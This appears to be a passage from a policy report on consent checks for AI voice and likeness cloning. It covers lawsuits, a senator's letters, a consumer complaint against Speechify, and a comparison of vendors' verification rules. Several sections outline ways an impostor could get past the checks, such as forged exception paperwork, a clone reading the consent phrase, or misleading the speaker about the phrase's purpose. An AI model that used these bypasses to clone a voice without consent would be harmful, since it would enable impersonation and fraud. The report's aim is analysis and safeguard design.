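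Misuse of sold likenesses is well documented. Synthesia approached the actor Dan Dewhirst in 2022 and paid for his likeness, which it marketed for company presentations and advertisements. The avatar then appeared in propaganda for the Venezuelan government, according to International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm, Finds His Face Used*. Dewhirst had agreed to be copied, so even the strictest consent gate would have approved the avatar. Synthesia also moderates content when customers make videos, which was the only safeguard that could have worked in a case like this.

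The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) describes an actor named Coy, whose partner's mother found videos of his double claiming to come from the future and predicting disasters. His contract ruled out only pornography, alcohol and tobacco. Alyssa Malchiodi, a lawyer quoted in PetaPixel's *Actors are Regretting Licensing Their Likeness to AI Companies* (2025), warns that many such contracts are "broad, perpetual and irrevocable" and says clients did not fully understand them.

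### The right person, but not a valid agreement

Coy knew he was selling a likeness, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors who sued Lovo, say they did not know they were selling theirs. According to Oetken's summary of the complaint, Lehrman asked the anonymous buyer to guarantee that the scripts would be used only for the research project, and the buyer replied that they "will not be used for anything else". BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reports seeing messages that promised academic research, which supports the actors' account.

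The couple found out by chance when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast he had never recorded. They say his clone had been the default voice in Lovo's software and may have been used in thousands of projects.

In July 2025 Oetken dismissed most of the actors' federal copyright and trademark claims but let others proceed, including claims for breach of contract and claims under New York's laws on consumer protection and the use of a person's voice. The contract claim survived because the actors had asked about the purpose in writing and had agreed to sell only if the buyers respected certain limits. Oetken held that online chat messages could record such a deal even though the buyers used screen names. He assumed the actors' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and did not decide whether Lovo had broken any promise.

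A court may never decide that. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026 and Oetken paused the case, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported two days later. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, and court records class the bankruptcy as one in which creditors can expect little or nothing, according to Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. The right to sue a company with so few assets is a poor substitute for valid consent.

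The Scottish voiceover artist Gayanne Potter is in a dispute with the Swedish company ReadSpeaker over what their contract allowed it to do with her voice. She recorded for the company in 2021, according to Claridge (2025), *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*. In May 2025 the train operator ScotRail introduced an artificial announcer called Iona, which ReadSpeaker had built from Potter's voice. Potter told the BBC that ReadSpeaker was using her voice without her consent. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* quotes ReadSpeaker's reply that the two "have a contract regarding the use of her voice". The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered train announcements.

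Potter offered to repay her fee if ReadSpeaker stopped using her voice, but the company refused, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. She argued that "You cannot consent to something that doesn't exist", meaning the AI of 2025. People often sign away future uses of their work, so her argument is too strong as a general rule, but someone who signed in 2021 could hardly have set a fee that accounted for a machine that would compete with them for jobs.

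ScotRail first said it had "no plans" to remove Iona, then promised a replacement "as soon as practicable", as the BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains* reported. In December 2025 it switched to an AI voice based on one of its own employees. The publicly owned railway removed Potter's voice because it was embarrassed; she had no agreed way to withdraw. The change did not settle whether ReadSpeaker could sell Iona to someone else.

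Companies have a fair argument against letting owners withdraw a voice at will, since a narrator could then pull out of a finished audiobook on the morning of its release. ElevenLabs' marketplace compromises by letting the owner choose a notice period. If the period is 30 days, customers who have already added the voice keep it for 30 days after the owner removes it, and they can keep using the audio they make in that time. A longer notice period may earn the owner a higher rate, but the owner can never shorten the period. This suits a planned retirement better than an emergency. An owner who discovers their voice in a propaganda video would have to persuade ElevenLabs to use its power to remove a voice immediately.

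### Exceptions for people who cannot read a phrase

Services that clone the voices of people who have died or lost their speech have to accept evidence other than a spoken phrase, and staff have to judge that evidence.

ElevenLabs has such a procedure for professional clones. Under its developer instructions, *Request PVC manual verification*, applicants can submit documents and an explanatory text, but the instructions do not specify which documents are accepted. The company also runs a programme that aims to give a million voices to people with permanent speech loss from conditions such as the nerve disease ALS. Patients and clinicians can apply directly, according to Plushcap's *ElevenLabs multilingual voice verification capabilities*, a summary of a company post.

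For these people the exception may be the only way to get their own voice back. But documents prove different things from a spoken phrase. A doctor's letter can show that someone has lost their speech without showing that the voice in an old recording is theirs or that they want a clone. An estate can prove a death and its own legal authority, but perhaps not what the dead person would have wanted.

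A stranger with the shopkeeper's radio interview could exploit this by posing as a relative and telling staff that the shopkeeper has had a stroke. The stranger would need a convincing story and some paperwork instead of a convincing voice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spoken check stops 95% of impostors, that everyone it stops then applies for an exception, and that staff believe one in five of them. The share who get a clone rises from 5% to

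$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.24$$

Making the spoken check perfect would only bring this down to 20%.

Smaller exceptions made by staff carry a similar risk. If a user has failed every attempt at the voice captcha, ElevenLabs support staff can clear the failures when "everything looks correct", which gives an impostor a new set of attempts. Synthesia's staff can move an avatar to another workspace on the owner's written authorisation, which someone could forge. No published case shows anyone obtaining a clone in any of these ways, but companies have little reason to publicise one.

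Abolishing the exceptions would hurt the people who most need clones. Staff could instead ask for evidence that is hard to fake by email. They could phone the clinic on its published number, or meet the patient on a video call, where the patient can answer through a speech device or by pointing. An old family video that shows the patient's face as they talk would link the voice to the person. These checks would take perhaps an hour per applicant and expose medical details, so the service should keep a record of the decision but not the medical file.

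### Controlling later use

The easiest protection to add is ordinary account security. Kirk recommends watching for stolen session tokens, capping how much a key can spend, and accepting a key only from known network addresses. This requires a service to record where its users connect from, which most online services already do. These measures would stop many thieves, but they would not stop a colleague with permission or protect against a deceptive contract.

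Logs could help more with those cases if the person whose voice or face is used saw them. Synthesia's *Manage Your Workspace* describes activity logs that an organisation's administrators can view, but those administrators may be the people an employee is worried about. Lehrman learned from a podcast that his clone existed. He would have known much sooner if Lovo had been willing to message speakers whenever a new customer started using their voice. Showing the speaker every script, as Sora showed people every draft, would reveal more but would also expose customers' private or confidential text. For voices on a marketplace, telling the speaker the customer's name and the type of content would often be enough.

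Notice is of little use to speakers unless they can act on it. A speaker should be able to block new audio immediately, at least while staff investigate a complaint, even if a notice period protects finished work. Such a block has almost no effect on privacy. It can't recall files that customers have already downloaded, and it gives an unhappy speaker some power to disrupt an honest business, which is a reason to limit it to new uses.

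Approving each use would give the speaker the most control. Diaz-Gomes recommends that organisations name an approver for videos, separate from the "talent" whose face appears in them. If the talent approved the videos instead, they would catch both propaganda and misuse by an employer. This is practical for a chief executive whose avatar appears in four videos a year, but someone whose popular voice is used in 3,000 projects would spend 100 hours reading at two minutes per project. Dewhirst would probably have settled for refusing political content in advance, which takes a few seconds.

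A service could also repeat the voice check whenever someone uses the clone. This would stop a nephew with the password, but it would also stop an assistant the shopkeeper had asked to update the phone messages, and anyone who can no longer speak. With a false rejection rate of 2%, a person who used their clone on 250 days a year would fail about five times. The service would also have to keep a voiceprint permanently. An intruder already in the account could use the clone to read the challenge phrase in the right voice, so the service would at least have to refuse to synthesize that phrase, as Saygili and colleagues' system does.

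Requiring identity documents at sign-up is the most intrusive remedy, and its benefit is limited. A passport identifies the person who opened the account, but not whose voice is in the sample or who is using the account now. It would help investigators trace a customer who misused a shared voice, but the market in stolen accounts suggests that some traces would lead to someone whose account was stolen. A database of passports stored next to voice recordings would also be valuable to thieves. The case for requiring documents is stronger for people who publish a voice for strangers to use, and they already need an account with the payment company Stripe to be paid by ElevenLabs.

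Lehrman and Sage would have gained more from an identity check on their buyers, who went by "User25199087" and "tomlsg". If the site had displayed the name Lovo, a quick search would have shown the actors that the company sold synthetic voices.

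## 2026: more services require a consent recording

By 2025 testers had shown that a stranger could clone someone's voice on most popular services by ticking a box. In 2026 a senator questioned four companies about this, and a consumer group complained to regulators about one of them, Speechify. Speechify has since replaced the typed consent in its developer service with a recording that it checks.

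### A senator's questions

On 16 April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed. Hassan represents New Hampshire, whose voters had received the fake Biden call, and is the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The companies could decline to answer, since a letter like this is not a subpoena, but Axios notes that such letters can signal where lawmakers may act.

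In the letters to ElevenLabs and Speechify that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, Hassan asks how each company verifies that a speaker has consented. She asks whether the company requires users to clone a voice from audio recorded in real time and, if not, why not. She also asks whether it requires authentic audio that is not public, such as a reading of a unique script, and how it makes sure that audio submitted for verification is authentic.

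The question about authenticity is the most useful, because testers had already beaten live-recording checks by playing back audio and required-statement checks by using cloned voices. A rule against public audio would exclude the shopkeeper's radio interview, but not a voicemail the shopkeeper had left for a nephew. The company would also struggle to find out whether a recording had ever been online.

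Hassan also asks each company how many attempts to clone a voice without consent it has detected, and how many of those it detected before the clone was made. Cloning services rarely publish such figures, which would cover only the attempts a company noticed. Suppose a company stopped 1,000 attempts, discovered 50 after the clone was made, and never noticed another 950. Its gate would have stopped half of the attempts, but its figures would suggest 95%.

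None of the four companies seems to have published a full reply. Lovo filed for liquidation six weeks after the letter, so it may never send one.

The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) cites FBI data showing that Americans reported losing more than $893 million in 2025 to scams involving AI. The case for urgency rests partly on this figure, but it covers all kinds of AI scams, so it doesn't show how much money better consent gates would save.

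### The complaint about Speechify Studio

On 27 July the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. UCLA law students prepared the complaint. It mainly concerns Speechify Studio, a voice-over product that offers cloning from $19 a month.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that Studio asked the speaker to read a script aloud but accepted a recording the testers played that did not match the script. A user could also skip the script by uploading a file. Studio then asked for a name and a ticked box, and the testers found no sign that it verified either.

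The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, Joe Biden. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Studio's script made copying Biden no harder than ElevenLabs' tick box had two and a half years earlier, at the time of the robocall. Studio also read out typical scam messages, including a boss's request for five $100 gift cards and a grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail.

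The complaint gives no count of attempts, but the main finding hardly depends on the number. Software that accepts a recording of entirely different words either isn't checking the words or is checking them too loosely to be useful. However, the complaint cites web pages last visited in April, so Studio may have changed between the tests and the filing.

Speechify may never have meant the script as a consent check. Its developer guide offers a similar text, comparing listening to a "storytelling rollercoaster", for anyone who needs something to read while recording a voice sample. Such a text is meant to produce clear, natural speech, so it does little harm if the speaker changes the words. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Studio presented its script among the steps for consent and verification, so a reasonable customer would take it for a safeguard. The script's purpose matters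 to the allegation that Speechify deceived its customers, but Studio would have accepted the shopkeeper's interview either way.

Studio's price was a weak barrier too. Only paying customers could use cloned voices in Studio, but the testers found that a voice cloned there also worked in Speechify's free reading app.

### Speechify's new check

Speechify also sells cloning to developers, who build it into their own products. Under the old method, a developer sent a voice sample with the speaker's full name and email address. An earlier version of Speechify's *Voice Cloning API* claimed this requirement meant that a voice was "only ever cloned with authorization". Speechify now describes the name and email as an assertion, which is more accurate because anyone could type them.

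The new method, which Speechify's *Create Voice* sets out, works as follows:

1. The developer's software sends Speechify the speaker's name and receives a challenge phrase. The phrase works once, expires after a short time, and is valid only for that developer's workspace.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer records it. The recording must last between five and 30 seconds.
3. The developer sends Speechify this recording and a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds.
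4. Speechify transcribes the consent recording and compares the words with the phrase.
5. Speechify checks that the same person speaks in the consent recording and the sample.
6. If both checks succeed, Speechify builds the clone from the sample and keeps the consent recording as evidence.

When Speechify refuses a recording, it returns one of three codes to show the developer whether the problem was the words, the voice or the audio itself. After a refusal, the phrase can't be reused, so the speaker has to read a new one. Separate codes help honest developers fix the problem, but an impostor can also use them to learn which check failed, so limiting repeated attempts becomes more important.

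Speechify added the voice comparison slightly later than the word comparison. Its *API* change notice of 16 August acknowledges that, until then, an account holder could read the phrase on the speaker's behalf. For a short time, then, the gate checked that the recording was fresh but not that it came from the person whose voice was being cloned.

Speechify also gave conflicting dates for ending the old method. Releasebot's *Speechify Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies companies' announcements, includes a September notice in which Speechify acknowledges that it told some customers the date was 1 September. In the same notice, Speechify promises that 7 October is "the date that holds", but it switched the old method off for every customer on 23 September.

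Speechify normally gives developers 12 months' notice of such a change. It justified the shorter period by calling cloning without a consent check "a safety liability", in notices that don't mention the complaint. Speechify announced the switch-off on 13 August, 17 days after the complaint. The dates alone can't show what prompted the change, because Speechify may well have been developing the new check for months, and Hassan's letter was sent in April.

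The new rule applies only to new clones. If somebody cloned the shopkeeper's voice in early August by typing a false name and email address, that clone still works. Deleting every older clone would have harmed honest customers, but Speechify could have given them a few months to supply a consent recording.

It is unclear whether Studio has changed. Speechify's notices cover the developer service, and its developer documentation treats the consumer app at speechify.com as a separate product. However, Speechify says that a voice cloned "under another Speechify product" can reach a developer's workspace through its creator's personal account. If that includes Studio, and Studio still accepts any audio, someone could bring a clone into the developer service without it ever passing the new check. No one has published a test of this.

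Under the new method, Speechify also no longer asks for the speaker's email address, or for anything in its place. An honest developer would have supplied a real address, which Speechify could have used to tell the speaker that the clone existed, though a dishonest developer could always invent one.

### Five attempts to pass

The table applies Speechify's published rules to five people who want a clone of the shopkeeper's voice. No one seems to have published an independent test of the new check, so some of the results are inferences.

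| What the consent recording contains | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An old interview with the shopkeeper | Refused for the wrong words | Documented |
| A stranger reading the phrase in their own voice | Refused for the wrong speaker | Documented |
| A clone reading the phrase, with a sample made by the same clone | Probably accepted | Inferred |
| The shopkeeper, misled about the purpose, reading the phrase | Accepted | Inferred |
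| The shopkeeper, willing to be cloned, reading into a poor microphone | Accepted or refused, depending on the sound | Codes documented, result inferred |

The old interview doesn't work as the consent recording because it doesn't contain the phrase. The stranger can still submit it as the voice sample, since Speechify accepts existing audio for that, but the shopkeeper must also say something new.

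The stranger who reads the phrase correctly fails the voice comparison instead, unless they happen to sound like the shopkeeper.

The cloned reading should pass both checks, since the words would be right and both recordings would come from the same software. None of the three refusal codes refers to synthetic speech.

Speechify could close part of this gap fairly easily. It watermarks the audio it generates and offers a tool that detects the watermark, so it could run that tool on every consent recording and refuse those made with its own voices. It is not known whether Speechify does this. The tool would not recognise speech from another company's product, and a general detector would make more mistakes, especially with unfamiliar cloning software.

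The misled shopkeeper is harder to protect because every answer the software can check is true. As with Hugging Face's gate, protection depends largely on whether the consent phrase mentions cloning.

Speechify tells developers to show the phrase exactly as it arrives, but developers control the rest of the screen. A dishonest app could put "Help us improve our phone line" above the phrase instead of explaining who will use the clone and for what, and Speechify would receive the same recording as it would from an honest app.

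The shopkeeper with the poor microphone could get any of the three codes. Speechify documents that too little speech makes a recording unusable. It is an inference that background noise might spoil the transcript, or that a cheap headset might make the voice seem different from a clean studio sample. Suppose noise causes the word check to fail for 6% of honest speakers, and the voice comparison then rejects 4% of the rest. The share who fail on the first attempt is

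$$1-(0.94 \times 0.96) \approx 0.10$$

One honest speaker in ten would then have to try again. Some would receive the code for a mismatched speaker, which a developer could easily take as an accusation of fraud. Speechify advises that rereading the phrase does not fix a speaker mismatch, which is good advice when somebody else is reading. The shopkeeper would do better to record the sample and the phrase with the same equipment.

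### How other services compare

According to ElevenLabs' voice cloning guide, both instant and professional clones now include a verification step based on the company's voice captcha. If so, the company has closed a gap that testers pointed out in 2024 and 2025. The guide is undated, and no outside tester seems to have confirmed that the service now blocks instant clones of a stranger's voice.

The guide also says that "verification cannot guarantee that the provided recording truly belongs to the requester". According to ElevenLabs, it can establish only that the requester was present and took part. This is less than I would expect from a check that compares two voices, as ElevenLabs said its professional captcha did in 2023. The newer check on instant clones may only have the user read something aloud, without a strict comparison, or ElevenLabs may just be careful not to promise too much.

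OpenAI now offers custom voices to selected business customers. The speaker records a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to make a synthetic model. The customer submits this with a separate sample of up to a minute, and the voices in the two recordings must match. OpenAI rejects any consent recording that departs from the script, so it should catch the spoken refusal that could pass Hugging Face's looser word count.

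OpenAI's sentence comes close to meeting the condition the company set in 2024, that the speaker should be "knowingly" adding their voice, because anyone who reads it aloud will almost certainly realize that a synthetic voice is involved. But like Microsoft's statement, the sentence is public and never changes. OpenAI also lets a customer reuse one consent recording when the same actor makes several attempts at a voice. This spares actors some repetition, but they may not know how many versions the customer has made.

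In Microsoft's statement for Personal Voice, the speaker names the company that will control the voice, while OpenAI's statement names only OpenAI.

Google's Instant Custom Voice, introduced in 2025, used a consent sentence almost identical to OpenAI's, with Google's name in it. Google also restricted the product to approved customers.

| Service | Freshness | Binding | Live capture | Test for synthetic speech | Identity |
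|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify, developer service | New phrase for each attempt | Compares voices | Developers send a file; Speechify's own website uses a microphone | None announced | Speaker's name, not verified |
| OpenAI | Fixed sentence, reusable recording | Compares voices | Customers send a file | None announced | OpenAI selects customers |
| ElevenLabs, professional clones | New text in the voice captcha | Compares voices | Speaker reads on request | None announced for the captcha | No document required for the voice check |
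| ElevenLabs, instant clones | Voice captcha, according to its guide | Unclear | Unclear | None announced for the captcha | No document required for the voice check |
| Microsoft, Personal Voice | Fixed statement with names | Compares voices | Microphone or file | None announced | Microsoft reviews customers; speaker's name not verified |
| Google, Instant Custom Voice (2025 rules) | Fixed sentence | Separate voice sample; comparison unclear | Developers send a file | None announced | Google approves customers |

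A company may use a detector without announcing it, since publicity would help attackers prepare. Judging by the published rules, though, a good clone of the shopkeeper threatens every service in the table.

OpenAI and Microsoft use predictable consent sentences, but they compensate by choosing their customers. That keeps out most pranksters but does less to stop an approved business from reusing an actor's recording. Speechify offers cloning to anyone on a paid plan, so it depends more on the check itself. Requiring a fresh phrase helps guard against old recordings, but Speechify weakens the check by accepting files, even though its *Voice Cloning Quickstart* tells developers to plan for "a live speaker at a microphone".

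OpenAI has another product that avoids the consent question in most cases. Any developer can describe a voice, such as a calm adult with a smooth tone, and OpenAI generates it without a recording of a real person. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person, but a description could still produce a voice that resembles somebody, who would have no chance to give or refuse consent. Still, for a business that just needs a pleasant voice on its phone line, this seems much better than persuading an employee to have their voice cloned.

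### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws deal with using a person's voice without permission and let companies decide how to check for it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, is the best-known American example. Public Citizen, a campaign group, describes it as protection against "strangers cloning one's voice and profiting off it". The act can also apply to suppliers of tools whose main purpose is making unauthorised copies of people's voices.

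The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify violates the ELVIS Act and digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. A general cloning service could argue that its main purpose is lawful, and a checked consent recording would support that argument. The ELVIS Act therefore gives services a reason to have a good consent gate, although it doesn't require one. A consent recording made with a cloned voice might help the company in the same way, at least until someone showed that it was fake.

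The complaint adds a new argument under federal consumer law. Consumer Reports had argued that leaving out a cheap safeguard could be unfair. The Consumer Federation of America argues that displaying a safeguard that does nothing is also deceptive, because it may lead customers to trust the product more. If regulators enforced only the rule against deception, a company could comply by removing its useless script and keeping the tick box. Regulators would also need the unfairness argument to make companies add a working check.

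Speechify might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which broadly protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The complaint's answer is that Speechify creates the audio and does not merely host it. This argument is strong because the user supplies a sample and some text, but Speechify's software produces the speech that could deceive a victim. However, the complaint only requests an investigation, and only a court could settle whether Section 230 applies.

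The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a national right over one's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors*, a statement from RIAA, the American record companies' trade group, which supports the bill. After that vote, the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House.

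The RIAA's summary of the bill emphasises removing fakes after they appear. Online platforms could avoid liability by promptly taking down unauthorised copies, and uses such as news and parody would be exempt. The summary does not mention a duty to check consent before making a clone. The right would cover everyone, so the shopkeeper could use it against a fake advertisement on a video site. It would be less useful against a scammer's phone call, because there would be nothing online to take down.

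California's AI Transparency Act also applies after a service has produced the audio. Speechify cites the act as its reason for offering a free public tool that reports whether a clip carries Speechify's watermark. The tool could help the shopkeeper show that a clip came from Speechify, but it could not help them show that they never agreed to the clone.

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* come closer to requiring a consent gate. Since January 2023, they have required services that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. Because the user, not the service, has to obtain the consent, a clear notice might satisfy this requirement without any voice comparison. Services must also verify their users' real identities.

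Some laws lead companies to stop offering cloning in a place instead of improving the consent check. In October 2026 Speechify, citing its legal obligations, began refusing cloning requests from certain jurisdictions, which it did not name. It judges location by the IP address of the machine that sends the request, so if a developer's server sends it, the server's location counts, not the app user's. The shopkeeper's location doesn't count either, so a law that leads Speechify to refuse requests from the shopkeeper's home state may not stop a developer elsewhere from using Speechify to clone the shopkeeper's voice.
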